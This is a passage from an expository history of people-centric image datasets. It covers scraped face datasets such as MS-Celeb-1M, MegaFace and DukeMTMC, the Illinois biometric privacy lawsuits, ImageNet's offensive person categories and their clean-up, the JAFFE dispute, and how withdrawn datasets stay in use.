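People tend to pose when they know about a camera, so researchers who wanted natural pictures had a reason not to ask permission, as did the makers of some handwriting datasets. In 2012 and 2013 a team led by Terrance Boult photographed students at the University of Colorado's Colorado Springs campus from a distance. The team later promoted the pictures as more realistic because the students had not known they were being photographed. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), which Helen Nissenbaum co-wrote, says that for such dataset makers the subjects' ignorance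 was "a feature, rather than a bug". Boult replied to critics that the images carried no biographical data and that he had waited five years before releasing them (Biometric Update's *UCCS facial recognition dataset creator says research succeeded and privacy concerns misplaced*).

Scale mattered even more after DeepFace. Facebook had trained it on 4.4 million pictures of about 4,000 of its users, and in 2015 Google trained a system on 200 million pictures of 8 million people. University researchers had no comparable collections, and photographing volunteers was too expensive. FERET cost about $5,400 per person, though that included research on algorithms. Even at a tenth of that price, a dataset of 100,000 people would have cost $54 million.

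Ethics rules did little to limit the scraping of faces from the web. Vice's *Facial Recognition Researcher Left a Trans Database Exposed for Years* describes a dataset that Karl Ricanek of the University of North Carolina Wilmington built from online videos of transgender people without applying for ethics review. The university told Vice that research on publicly available data does not always need approval. Ricanek said he had written to everyone he could find and nobody had refused, but silence from people who may never have seen his message is not consent. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a large web-scraped image collection, argues that data a program can copy from a website are not necessarily "publicly available" in the legal sense.

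Web scraping also gave researchers less control over quality. They can record each sitter's age or ethnicity in a photo session, but they cannot easily do that for millions of downloaded pictures. Mislabeled identities became common. One cleaned version of Microsoft's celebrity dataset keeps 5.2 million of the original 10 million images.

### MS-Celeb-1M, MegaFace and DukeMTMC

Microsoft Research released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016. It has about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, which the makers collected through search engines. They also published a list of a million names, including 900,000 without pictures, so that others could collect more. Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021) shows how loosely they used the word "celebrity". The people pictured included 798 whom Wikipedia describes as journalists. The list of names included Julie Brill, a former US privacy regulator, and Shoshana Zuboff,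 who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Microsoft allowed the dataset to be used only for non-commercial research, but companies entered its competitions, and one, OrionStar of Beijing, advertised its win.

MegaFace, from the University of Washington, mostly shows people who are not famous. Its images came from a collection of 100 million Flickr photographs and videos that Yahoo released for research in 2014. The training set contains 4.7 million faces of 672,057 people, from the albums of 48,383 Flickr users. The makers did not know the people's names, so they grouped similar faces within each user's albums. According to Harvey's *MegaFace Dataset* (2021), 69 per cent of the photographs had licences that prohibited commercial use. All the licences required credit to the photographer, but the dataset included no credits.

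Samsung, Google and Intel helped fund MegaFace. Those who downloaded it included the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Harvey also found requests from Europol and the Turkish police. *New York Times* reporters traced some of the people in the dataset through the Flickr accounts, including two children in Illinois whose mother had opened an account in 2005 and forgotten about it (Biometric Update's *MegaFace facial recognition dataset origin raises privacy and liability concerns*).

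DukeMTMC is a video dataset made for programs that follow a person from one camera to the next. In March 2014, researchers at Duke University in North Carolina placed eight cameras around the campus and recorded students walking between lectures, including some entering the chapel. The US Army Research Laboratory paid for part of the work. The researchers mention 2,700 people in their paper, label 1,812 in their data file, and usually give the number as 2,000 in later work (Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset*, 2021).

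Carlo Tomasi, who led the Duke project, had ethics approval and put up posters at every entrance to the recording area, with contact details for anyone who wanted their images erased. Nobody got in touch. But the approval was for recording indoors, and Tomasi recorded outdoors and put the data online without protections. He admitted both departures in a letter to the student newspaper (Duke Chronicle's *Video analysis research at Duke*, 2019), and added, correctly, that he had never worked on face recognition. Others later made a face-recognition dataset from the footage.

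### The exposure of 2019

IBM set off the public argument with a dataset meant to make face recognition fairer. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had shown that commercial programs that guess a person's gender made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, about a million Flickr photographs with measurements of each face, so that researchers could check how varied their own datasets were. It included only pictures with a Creative Commons licence, so the people in it included friends and relatives of those who had let others reuse their photographs.

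On 12 March NBC News reported that IBM had told neither the photographers nor the people in the pictures about the dataset. IBM answered that the dataset was for research, not commercial use (Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images*, 2019). It also promised to remove pictures on request, but it sent the dataset only to research teams, so people had no easy way to find out whether they were in it. Robitzki, in *Finders Keepers*, relays NBC's account of a photographer who had more than 1,000 pictures in the dataset and got four of them deleted. Ryan Merkley, then head of Creative Commons, said that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

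Meanwhile the artist Adam Harvey and the programmer Jules LaPlace traced where face datasets were being used. For each dataset, they collected the papers that cited it, checked which ones had used the data, and mapped the institutions behind them. In more than 100 papers using DukeMTMC, they found over twice as many citations from China as from the United States. The users included two Chinese military universities and SenseTime, a company linked to the surveillance of Uyghurs. They also included the US Department of Homeland Security, IBM and Microsoft.

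This method shows who published research with a dataset, but not who built it into a product. Companies and police forces that use the data without publishing do not appear on the maps. A high count in China also partly reflects how much computer-vision research the country produces.

The *Financial Times* reported the findings on Microsoft in April 2019. By early June, Microsoft, Duke and Stanford had taken datasets offline. Stanford's dataset, Brainwash, came from a webcam in a San Francisco café of the same name. Ethics boards had approved the campus and café projects, according to Nextgov's *You No Longer Own Your Face* (2019). The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace in 2020. That year, *An Ethical Highlighter* reviewed 14 prominent datasets of people and found that 11 were no longer available from their makers.

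*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) attributes the withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M to the lack of consent. Microsoft gave a different reason at the time, telling the *Financial Times* that "the research challenge is over". Copies remained in use. *How Private is Private?* (2026) uses MegaFace and a version of MS-Celeb-1M, while acknowledging that nobody in them gave individual consent.

### The lawsuits in Illinois

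The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to inform people and get a written release before it collects their fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of their face geometry. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The act does not count photographs as biometric identifiers, so disputes over face datasets are about the measurements made from the photographs.

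In 2020 two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM and four companies that they accused of using Diversity in Faces. The dataset contained 61 of Vance's Flickr photographs and 24 of Janecyk's. Janecyk photographed strangers on the streets of Chicago, so most of the people in his pictures could not have known that they might have a claim.

| Company | Outcome |
|---|---|
| IBM | A judge let most of the claims proceed in 2020; the parties later agreed to a dismissal |
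| FaceFirst | Dismissal by agreement |
| Microsoft | Judgment for the company, October 2022 |
| Amazon | Judgment for the company, 2022 |
| Google | Judgment for the company in March 2024, then an amended complaint and a settlement in October 2025 |

IBM argued that the law did not cover its dataset because the measurements came from photographs, but the judge was not persuaded (Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*). This early ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and no court later decided whether IBM had broken the law.

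Microsoft won mainly because the act does not apply outside Illinois. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022), found that the company had downloaded the dataset in Washington and New York. A contractor downloaded it to find passport-style pictures, and a student intern downloaded it to find several pictures of each person. Both looked at some of the images and decided not to use them.

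Vance and Janecyk also claimed unjust enrichment, as Henrietta Lacks's estate did. The estate could name products, but Vance and Janecyk could not show that Microsoft had gained anything from a dataset its staff had rejected, and their claim failed. Amazon won on similar grounds, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*.

Google's first victory also rested on the act's territorial limits (Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Privacy Class Action Over Use of IBM Photo Database*, 2024). The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint, and Google got only part of it dismissed. The two sides then settled on undisclosed terms. MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) dates the settlement to a filing of 10 October. Like the Lacks settlements, this one leaves the main legal question open.

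### Whether being in the data makes a person easier to identify

In *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, Dulhanty and Wong (2020) of the University of Waterloo in Canada tested whether a system recognises people better if it was trained on their pictures. They used ArcFace, a leading open-source program trained on a cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M. ArcFace turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers, and pictures of the same person should get similar lists.

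They took their test pictures from VGGFace2, another scraped dataset. By comparing names, they picked 1,000 people who were also in ArcFace's training data and 1,000 who were not, half of them women in each group, with 50 pictures of each. The search worked as follows:

1. They hid one picture of a person among about a million MegaFace pictures of other people.
2. They used each of the person's other 49 pictures as a search, and ArcFace ranked the whole collection by similarity.
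3. They repeated this with each of the 50 pictures as the hidden one, which gave 2.45 million searches per group.

| | People in the training data | People not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden picture ranked first | 79.71% | 75.73% |
| The same, women only | 80.93% | 74.17% |
| The same, men only | 78.50% | 77.30% |
| Hidden picture in the first ten | 90.82% | 86.58% |

Being in the training data raised the success rate by about four percentage points, cutting failures by about one-sixth. The increase was 6.8 points for women and 1.2 for men. Dulhanty and Wong suggest that the training data may have contained mostly men, making the program worse at recognising women it had not seen before.

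The result comes from one program and one training set. It may overstate the effect, because both datasets came from web searches and some of the test pictures may have been in the training data. People who appear in both collections may also be more famous than the others and have clearer photographs online.

Dulhanty and Wong stress the loss of privacy for people in the training data, since none of the seven major training sets they list was collected with informed consent. For everyone else, the accuracy of the resulting programs matters more. ArcFace correctly identified people who were not in its training data three times out of four, from among a million faces. Even if everyone in a training set had consented, a program trained on it could still identify people who had not. A person becomes identifiable when the collection being searched includes a named picture of them.

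Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV. The act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so the ban may not apply to an academic benchmark. The word "untargeted" clearly describes a program that copies every face it finds, but it may not describe the method of Microsoft's researchers, who searched for particular people using a list of a million names.

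## ImageNet and the first critical histories of datasets

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million pictures from the web, sorted under English nouns. Fei-Fei Li and her team built it to teach programs to recognise objects, but more than a million of the pictures were in categories of people, among them "loser" and "kleptomaniac". Scholars wrote the first critical histories of datasets when they tried to explain how such labels had got into the most influential benchmark in computer vision.

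### How Li's team built it

Li joined the computer science department at Princeton University in 2007. There she met Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who worked on WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English that the psychologist George Miller had started in the 1980s. WordNet groups words with the same meaning, such as "car" and "auto", and arranges the groups in a tree. A chair is a kind of seat, a seat is a kind of furniture, and so on up to "entity".

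According to Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Lines of Sight*, Fellbaum's group tried to match each word with one picture but gave up because the task was too big. Li took over the project's name and expanded the plan, aiming to "map out the entire world of objects" with many pictures for every noun. Senior colleagues advised her against it, and reviewers rejected her applications for federal funding, commenting that the project's only redeeming feature was that she was a woman.

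The team entered WordNet's nouns into several image search engines, adding related words and translations to get more varied results, and also took pictures from Flickr. Li later described scripts that used changing internet addresses to get around websites' defences against bulk copying. Only about one search result in ten matched the noun, so people had to check the images.

Li's team hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a review by ImageNet's own team, describes the work. Each worker saw one concept, such as "Burmese cat", with its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures. They clicked every picture that contained one, whatever else was in it. A picture entered the dataset when enough workers agreed, and the team required more agreement for concepts that were harder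 to judge by eye.

In a 2015 TED talk, Li said that almost 50,000 workers in 167 countries had helped sort nearly a billion candidate pictures. The workers averaged 50 pictures a minute, so looking at each picture once would have taken about 333,000 hours, or more than 160 years of full-time work.

Hanna and colleagues write that the ImageNet team finished all 14 million pictures in 2009. According to a more detailed chronology in Luccioni and Crawford's *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (2024), the team announced the dataset in 2009 with 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories and released the full 14.2 million, in 21,841 categories, in autumn 2011.

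### The contest that made it famous

Few researchers used ImageNet at first. In 2010 Li's team started an annual contest on a subset of 1,000 categories. Entrants trained their programs on labelled pictures and submitted predictions for a test set whose labels the organisers kept secret. Because many pictures show several things, a program could make five guesses for each picture, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

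The leading programs of 2011 had an error rate of about 25 per cent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto reached about 16 per cent on a test set of 100,000 pictures with a neural network called AlexNet. Until then, researchers had designed most visual features by hand, as Boland and Murphy did for pictures of HeLa cells. AlexNet learned its features from the data, which required a great many pictures and fast processors.

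In 2017, the contest's last year, the best error rate was below 3 per cent. By then neural networks were the standard method in computer vision, and many other researchers had copied ImageNet's practice of scraping the web and paying people to check the results.

### What the photographed people and the workers knew

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, report that none of the pictures in ImageNet or five similar collections were obtained with the consent of the people in them. People pictured in ImageNet would also have had trouble finding out that they were included. Its labels are nouns, so they could not look themselves up by name, and the photographs might have come from someone else's album.

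Workers accepted or rejected pictures for a word that somebody else had chosen, so a worker who received "philanthropist" had to decide which strangers looked like one. The materials that Yang and colleagues list include no explanation for workers of what the collection was for. Some workers also had to look at pornography, since pornographic pictures passed the check and stayed in the dataset.

### "Excavating AI"

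In September 2019 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen opened *Training Humans*, an exhibition of pictures used to train AI, at the Fondazione Prada in Milan. Their accompanying essay, *Excavating AI*, described how ImageNet categorised people. The largest category was "gal", followed by "grandfather", "dad" and "chief executive officer". Other categories sorted people by race, sexuality, criminality or supposed character. ImageNet had a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser" and a pregnant woman asleep on an aeroplane under "snob".

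A program can learn to recognise a kleptomaniac from photographs only if kleptomaniacs look alike. Crawford and Paglen compared this assumption to physiognomy, the discredited belief that a person's face reveals their character. They argued that deleting the slurs would not help, because somebody would still be deciding what a stranger's photograph meant. This is convincing for "debtor" or "snob", which nobody can see in a picture. It is less convincing for "scuba diver", and they overreach in claiming that politics infuses even the pictures of apples and every other layer of every training set.

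Crawford and Paglen made ImageNet Roulette, a public website that labelled the faces in uploaded photographs. It labelled a *Guardian* journalist, Julia Carrie Wong, with an ethnic slur. Paglen's studio had trained the program only on ImageNet's categories of people, to show what such labels could do. The site therefore did not show that any product was using them, and Crawford and Paglen acknowledged that researchers typically used ImageNet for object recognition.

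ImageNet's makers took about 1.2 million pictures of people offline in January 2019. Crawford and Paglen report this in their essay, which appeared eight months later and so did not cause the removal. The full dataset had been online for years by then, and according to Wired (2019) its creators acknowledged that their early quality control had been ineffective.

### The ImageNet team's own review

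Yang and colleagues published the team's review in December 2019. When Li's team built the dataset, it dropped every category that WordNet marked as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur, but WordNet had not marked all the offensive categories. For the review, twelve graduate students went through the 2,832 categories of people and flagged any name that was offensive in itself or could offend if applied wrongly, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. They flagged 1,593 categories, which held 600,040 pictures. The panel was narrow because all twelve students came from one department, but they had instructions to flag anything doubtful, and losing a harmless category matters little.

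That left 1,239 categories, and the team judged that only 158 described something a viewer could see. A 2021 release made both cuts, removing more than 90% of ImageNet's categories of people.

Yang and colleagues also paid workers to estimate the gender, skin colour and age of the people in the remaining categories. They decided that publishing these guesses about individuals would be wrong, and planned a web tool that would use them to return a more balanced selection of pictures. They warned that a "safe" category was only one with an inoffensive name, and that inferring from someone's appearance that they belonged to it might still be unethical. Their review did not cover the privacy of the people in the pictures.

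The team later studied privacy in the 1,000-category subset that most researchers use. Only three of its categories are of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But people also appear in many of the pictures of objects. The team ran Amazon's face-detection software over 1,431,093 pictures, had workers check the results, and found 562,626 faces in about 17 per cent of the pictures.

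In 2022 Li's team released a version of ImageNet with the faces blurred. Programs that used the blurred pictures lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy, because most of the categories are animals and objects. Recognisable strangers had therefore never been necessary for the benchmark's main use. But the people in the pictures still had not consented, and a friend might still recognise someone by her clothes or surroundings. The team also continued to offer the unblurred pictures.

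### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

In 2020 Vinay Prabhu of UnifyID and Abeba Birhane of University College Dublin audited the same 1,000-category subset. They used programs to estimate people's ages and flag possible nudity, and then examined flagged categories by hand. They found pornographic pictures, photographs taken up women's skirts, and pictures taken of women on beaches without their knowledge. Using a commercial reverse image search service, they easily traced some of the people, including teachers, medical professionals and academics. Prabhu and Birhane alerted the dataset's makers but did not publish the number or location of these pictures, so that nobody could use the audit to find them.

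They also looked at 80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had made a few years before ImageNet. Its makers had also searched the web for WordNet's nouns, but had not paid workers to check the results. The makers estimated that 23 per cent of the 79 million pictures, or about 18 million, showed people. The labels included the N-word.

The makers withdrew the dataset after the press reported on a preprint of the audit, and Birhane credits the audit with the withdrawal. In a notice, the makers explained that there were too many pictures, and that they were too small at 32 by 32 pixels, for people to check reliably. They also asked users to delete their copies. The simple fix of dropping the offensive labels, as ImageNet's team did, could have left offensive pictures under other labels, because nobody had ever checked the pictures.

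Prabhu and Birhane found that a newer dataset from the Chinese company Tencent included at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's team had rejected. They could check this because Tencent had published its categories. Outsiders cannot audit JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of more than 300 million pictures, because Google has never released it.

### Who uses the cleaned version

Luccioni and Crawford examined what the clean-up of ImageNet had achieved. Crawford was partly judging the response to her own essay, but their main evidence is a count that anyone can repeat. They identified five official versions of ImageNet and four made by other researchers, then checked which version developers had used to train 65 models in a popular software library.

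| Version | Models |
|---|---|
| Google's internal copy of the 2011 release, with two extra categories | 32 |
| Official 2011 release | 24 |
| Microsoft's internal copy of the 2011 release | 6 |
| A trimmed version by outside researchers | 2 |
| Official 2021 release, after the clean-up | 1 |

Developers had trained 20 of these models since the clean-up, and only one used the new version. The 65 models belong to 14 families, so they represent fewer than 65 separate decisions, but 13 of the 14 families did not use the new version. The official site no longer offers the 2011 release, although copies circulate elsewhere.

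ImageNet's categories may matter even to an engineer who never uses them. Developers often train a model on ImageNet and then adapt it to a task with new categories. Luccioni argues in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* that what the model learned from ImageNet's pictures and labels carries over. That is plausible, but her short essay does not measure how much carries over.

The cleaned version also kept 25,593 pictures from 1,424 of the removed categories, because they were in another category too. Some pictures from "cover girl" are now labelled "G-string". The category "sleeper" includes people photographed by strangers while asleep on trains, and "schoolchild" includes recognisable children. Luccioni and Crawford write that the twelve students had judged the images, but the students judged only the category names, which explains why graphic pictures of women in labour remained under the inoffensive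 word "birth".

### Genealogy as a method

Several of these critics were also writing history. Denton and colleagues, who set out their four questions about benchmarks in 2020, call their approach genealogy, a term they take from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who took it from Friedrich Nietzsche. A genealogist takes something that now seems natural and looks for the decisions, accidents and interests that produced it. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault asked how prison had become the obvious punishment for almost any serious crime, when European states had long relied on public executions and other physical punishments. He traced prison routines partly to methods of control that armies, schools and workshops had developed.

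For ImageNet, this means asking why a picture should be labeled with a single noun, why strangers working quickly should decide whether the noun fits, and what else the makers could have done. Crawford and Paglen call their method an "archeology" of datasets, another of Foucault's terms, and Denton and colleagues say that work was a large part of their motivation.

Denton and colleagues carried out part of their plan in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (2021). They studied the major texts about ImageNet's creation and influence using critical discourse analysis, which means reading texts for the assumptions and power relations behind their wording. They concluded that ImageNet and other large vision datasets rest on three ideas:

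- Gathering more data is the way forward. When critics point out that a dataset represents some group badly, for example, its defenders often propose collecting more pictures of that group.
- Computation can establish what a picture means. ImageNet's makers treated the meaning of a photograph as settled once enough workers had agreed on a word from WordNet.
- Some of the labour can stay out of sight. The workers who checked ImageNet's pictures are usually an anonymous step in its story, while Li and Krizhevsky are famous.

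Published texts are good evidence of how scientists justified their choices in public but weaker evidence of why they made them, because people tidy up their reasons when they write. The 2020 plan therefore included interviews with dataset makers and visits to laboratories.

Other studies have since interviewed dataset makers. For *The Social Construction of Datasets* (2024), Will Orr and Crawford spoke to 18 of them, who described weighing size against cost, taking shortcuts when they compiled and checked data, and being unsure who was responsible for a dataset once it was public. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Dora Zhao and colleagues interviewed 30 dataset makers about the obstacles to making datasets fairer. Dataset makers now know which practices their critics dislike, which may affect what they say in interviews.

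A genealogist also has to show that things could have gone differently, which is harder than showing that somebody made a choice. Hanna and colleagues call AI's reliance on huge amounts of data "contingent and accidental". ImageNet nearly didn't happen, since its funding was rejected and colleagues discouraged Li. But the MIT group had already built a larger collection using the same dictionary, WordNet, and the same kind of searches. Without Li, somebody else would probably have made a big dataset from the web. Details such as the use of WordNet's categories of people were easier to avoid.

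### The JAFFE dispute

The sharpest challenge to these histories came from a dataset maker. Before turning to ImageNet, Crawford and Paglen had explained their method with JAFFE (Japanese Female Facial Expression), a set of photographs of ten women. They wrote that its purpose was to help machines recognise emotions in new pictures. They thought it assumed, among other things, that there are six emotions plus a neutral state, and that a woman's face reliably shows what she feels.

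Michael Lyons, who made JAFFE in 1996 with Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba, rejected nearly all of this. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), he writes that the three wanted to test a mathematical model of how the brain's visual system represents faces. Volunteers from the psychology department of Kyushu University posed each expression three or four times, watching their reflections in a plastic pane and pressing the camera's shutter themselves. Sixty other women then rated how strongly each picture showed each of six expressions. The researchers compared these ratings with the model and did not train a program to recognise anything.

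The photographs became training data only after Zhengyou Zhang, a computer vision researcher, suggested the idea to Lyons. The team shared them with other scientists, and the set became a popular benchmark. The accompanying file includes a warning that expressions are always mixtures of emotions, and that each label is only the pose the researchers requested.

Lyons is right about the purpose, as the original paper shows. Part of the criticism still applies to how people used JAFFE later. In 2007 Lyons doubted that better scores on such benchmarks had much to do with recognising emotion, and he accepts that users who skip the documentation might think the labels record real feelings. Crawford and Paglen could have made that argument about the users, but they attributed the assumptions to the dataset itself.

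Lyons's other charge concerned permission. The volunteers had agreed to the use of their photographs in non-commercial research, and JAFFE's terms of use reflected this. Crawford and Paglen exhibited the pictures in Milan, and in January 2020 at a Prada event in Paris, without asking the women or the researchers. Lyons described what followed in an earlier article, *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020). Visitors and journalists photographed the walls and posted the results online. A picture clearly showing one of the women, by then a professional with a public profile, went on sale at the agency Getty Images. She was dismayed when Lyons told her, and he needed several days of emails and phone calls to get the picture removed.

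The Fondazione Prada wrote to Lyons that the exhibitions were non-commercial scientific research. That is hard to accept for a show with an entrance fee and a catalogue for sale. In an interview, Crawford said that anyone who recognised a face could have it taken down. Lyons replied that consent must come beforehand. He also pointed out that IBM had made a similar promise about Diversity in Faces, which Crawford and Paglen criticise in the same essay.

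The journal *AI & Society* had also published the essay. In a correction of November 2021, Crawford and Paglen stated that the editor-in-chief had removed a figure because of copyright and consent concerns, and that the sentence about JAFFE's purpose had been removed. That sentence was still on the essay's own website in August 2026.

One reasonable argument for showing such material is that the public can hardly judge training pictures it never sees. Paglen Studio's *Training Humans* describes a similar aim, to open up AI's "black boxes". The pictures can serve this purpose without recognisable faces. Crawford and Paglen covered the faces in some of the ImageNet pictures in their essay, and Luccioni and Crawford pixelated theirs in 2024.

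### Whether a bad origin makes a result false

Scientists can object to these histories on the grounds that a dataset's origin does not change anyone's score, and they can object similarly to questions about where HeLa cells came from. Philosophers call rejecting a claim merely because of its origin the genetic fallacy. ImageNet's defenders can add that the offensive categories were not in the ImageNet contest.

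The better argument from ImageNet's critics is that researchers can learn from a dataset's history which errors and omissions to look for. Other researchers can then check for them, and several of the suspicions raised by ImageNet's history have turned out to be justified. The critics rarely claim that the contest gave a false result.

| How the dataset was made | What to look for | What researchers found |
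|---|---|---|
| Workers checked one word at a time and ignored everything else in the picture | Pictures with several correct labels, or none | When Beyer and colleagues relabelled 50,000 contest pictures in 2020, more than 3,000 had no valid label |
| The pictures came from search engines and photo-sharing sites | Parts of the world that are missing | Most pictures came from Europe and the United States, and programs did worse on pictures from elsewhere |
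| WordNet lists each sense of a word separately | Categories that overlap | The cleaned version has two categories called "captain" and two called "runner" |

The history also helps to explain the scores. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new test pictures, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them. Luccioni and Crawford take this as a sign that the programs had fitted the old data too closely, but Recht's team thought it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder. When the team kept only pictures that nearly all the Mechanical Turk workers had accepted, the gap disappeared. An ImageNet score therefore depends partly on how much agreement among workers was required to include a picture. The ranking of the programs hardly changed, as with the recovered MNIST digits, so the objection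 holds much better for rankings than for scores.

JAFFE's history is useful in the same way. Its labels record the pose the researchers requested, and Gyoba had warned at the start that Japanese viewers would not reliably recognise fear. Viewers rated fear highest in only a quarter of the pictures labelled "fear", and more often chose surprise or disgust. A program that labels one of these pictures "surprise" may agree with most human viewers and still be marked wrong.

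Historians of datasets have to check their own claims just as carefully. Crawford and Paglen wrote that JAFFE assumes a uniform link between face and feeling, but the ratings supplied with the photographs show how much the expressions varied, even between two pictures of the same woman posing the same emotion.

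## What happens after a dataset is withdrawn

Taking a dataset off its makers' website seldom ends its use. By then other people have copied it, built new datasets from it and trained programs on it, and the makers cannot undo this. The Pima table and old versions of the Enron emails survived in this way after they were removed, but the fullest evidence comes from the face and person datasets that went offline in 2019.

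### Counting uses after the takedowns

In 2021 Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, followed three datasets through nearly 1,000 papers. They chose MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC as the most cited face or person datasets that their makers had withdrawn. They added Labeled Faces in the Wild, which was still available, because researchers had cited it heavily since 2007. The count had four steps:

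1. They searched papers citing each dataset for derived datasets, meaning new datasets made by selecting, relabelling or processing an older one, and for models trained on the data.
2. They collected the papers that cited a dataset or its better-known derivatives: 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for Labeled Faces in the Wild.
3. They sampled a fifth of each group or 400 papers, whichever was fewer, which gave 946 different papers.
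4. Peng read the sample and recorded which version of the data, if any, each paper had used.

The study found 179 papers that used DukeMTMC in some form, 114 that used MS-Celeb-1M and 152 that used Labeled Faces in the Wild. Its summary swaps the first two figures, but the order here matches its detailed list, which has 185 uses of DukeMTMC and 113 of MS-Celeb-1M.

The samples included these uses in papers published in 2020, after both withdrawals:

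| What the paper used | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| A derived dataset | 72 | 17 |
| A model already trained on the data | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

The samples covered a fifth of the papers, so there were probably about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in that year. Some of the research probably began before the withdrawals, and some papers may already have been under review. But the count excludes derivatives the team did not find and all use outside published research. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the team had counted at least 135 papers that used the Duke footage after its removal, many of them at leading conferences.

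One person read all the papers, so nobody measured how often a second reader would have disagreed. In 42 papers, Peng could not tell which dataset the researchers had used. Seven of them, for example, mentioned a "cleaned" MS-Celeb-1M without specifying which of several cleaned versions it was.

The team found 41 derivatives of the three datasets: 35 datasets and six kinds of trained model. They judged that 21 of the 41 made a new application possible. One added face masks to the images in Labeled Faces in the Wild during the COVID-19 pandemic, so that programs could learn to recognise people wearing them. Seven added labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness".

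Nobody seems to have repeated the full count, but smaller checks show that the data still circulate. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) lists MS-Celeb-1M and two other major face datasets as unavailable from their original sources but "frequently redistributed online". *MSConv* (2025) trains a face-recognition program on MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with 5.1 million pictures, and describes that version as widely used in recent years. Papers from April, October and November 2026 also use cleaned versions.

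### How the data persist

The simplest way for a withdrawn dataset to remain available is through a copy on another site. MS-Celeb-1M stayed available through Academic Torrents, where users download pieces of a file from each other's computers. Closing Microsoft's own website for the dataset could not stop people who already had the file from sharing it.

People also repost datasets after a site removes them. In 2019 a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children, half of them from websites about autism, and posted them on Kaggle for use in training software to detect autism. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* reports that Kaggle had removed the dataset by May 2022. Piosenka then put it on Google Drive, and two other people posted what appeared to be copies on Kaggle. At least 90 publications cite a version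 of the dataset.

Derived datasets are harder to take out of use, because people may not know that they come from withdrawn data. DukeMTMC-ReID consists of images of pedestrians cut from the Duke footage, and is used to test whether a program recognises the same person on another camera. It accounted for 63 of the 73 uses in 2020, and anyone could still download it in 2021, although the team found no remaining copy of the full original. Two of the most popular image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, are small labelled selections from 80 Million Tiny Images. CIFAR-100 has categories for babies, boys and girls. Researchers kept using both benchmarks after the makers of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020.

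Models trained on a withdrawn dataset extend its influence to people who never handle the images. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 were still available in 2021. Only three of the 21 kept Microsoft's restriction to non-commercial research. Nine had licences that allow commercial use, and nine had no licence. In an online discussion, one programmer said people assume a dataset's licence does not bind models trained on it "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". This evidence is anecdotal, and courts have not settled whether such licences bind the models.

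Researchers who know a dataset has been withdrawn may still use it to compare their results with older ones. *FunFace* (2026) proposes a training method for face recognition and tests it on two cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M. Its ethics statement acknowledges the withdrawal and gives "fair comparison with prior work" as the reason. The paper lists published results from eleven earlier methods for one of these versions, MS1MV2, and from two for WebFace4M, a newer scraped dataset that is still available.

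AdaFace, an earlier method, correctly matched 96.89 per cent of pairs on a standard test when its makers trained it on MS1MV2, and 97.39 per cent when they trained it on WebFace4M. With the same training data, the new method and AdaFace never differed by more than 0.11 points on that test. A researcher who used only the newer data would therefore have to retrain the older methods to tell whether a better score came from the method or the pictures. That would take time and computing but is possible, so the old data are convenient for this purpose but not strictly necessary. *FunFace* also promises to release its trained models, which will add to those in circulation.

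Researchers who switch to newer data may still be using the same people's faces. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) compared MS1MV3 with WebFace42M, the much larger collection from which WebFace4M comes. It flagged 82,780 of the 93,431 identities in MS1MV3, or 89 per cent, as also present in WebFace42M. This is an estimate from automatic face matching, but it suggests that most people in Microsoft's dataset are also in its successor, whose creators did not ask for their consent either.

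### Ways of withdrawing a dataset

Makers who want to stop distributing a dataset can remove it without comment, remove it with an explanation, restrict who gets it, or issue a corrected version.

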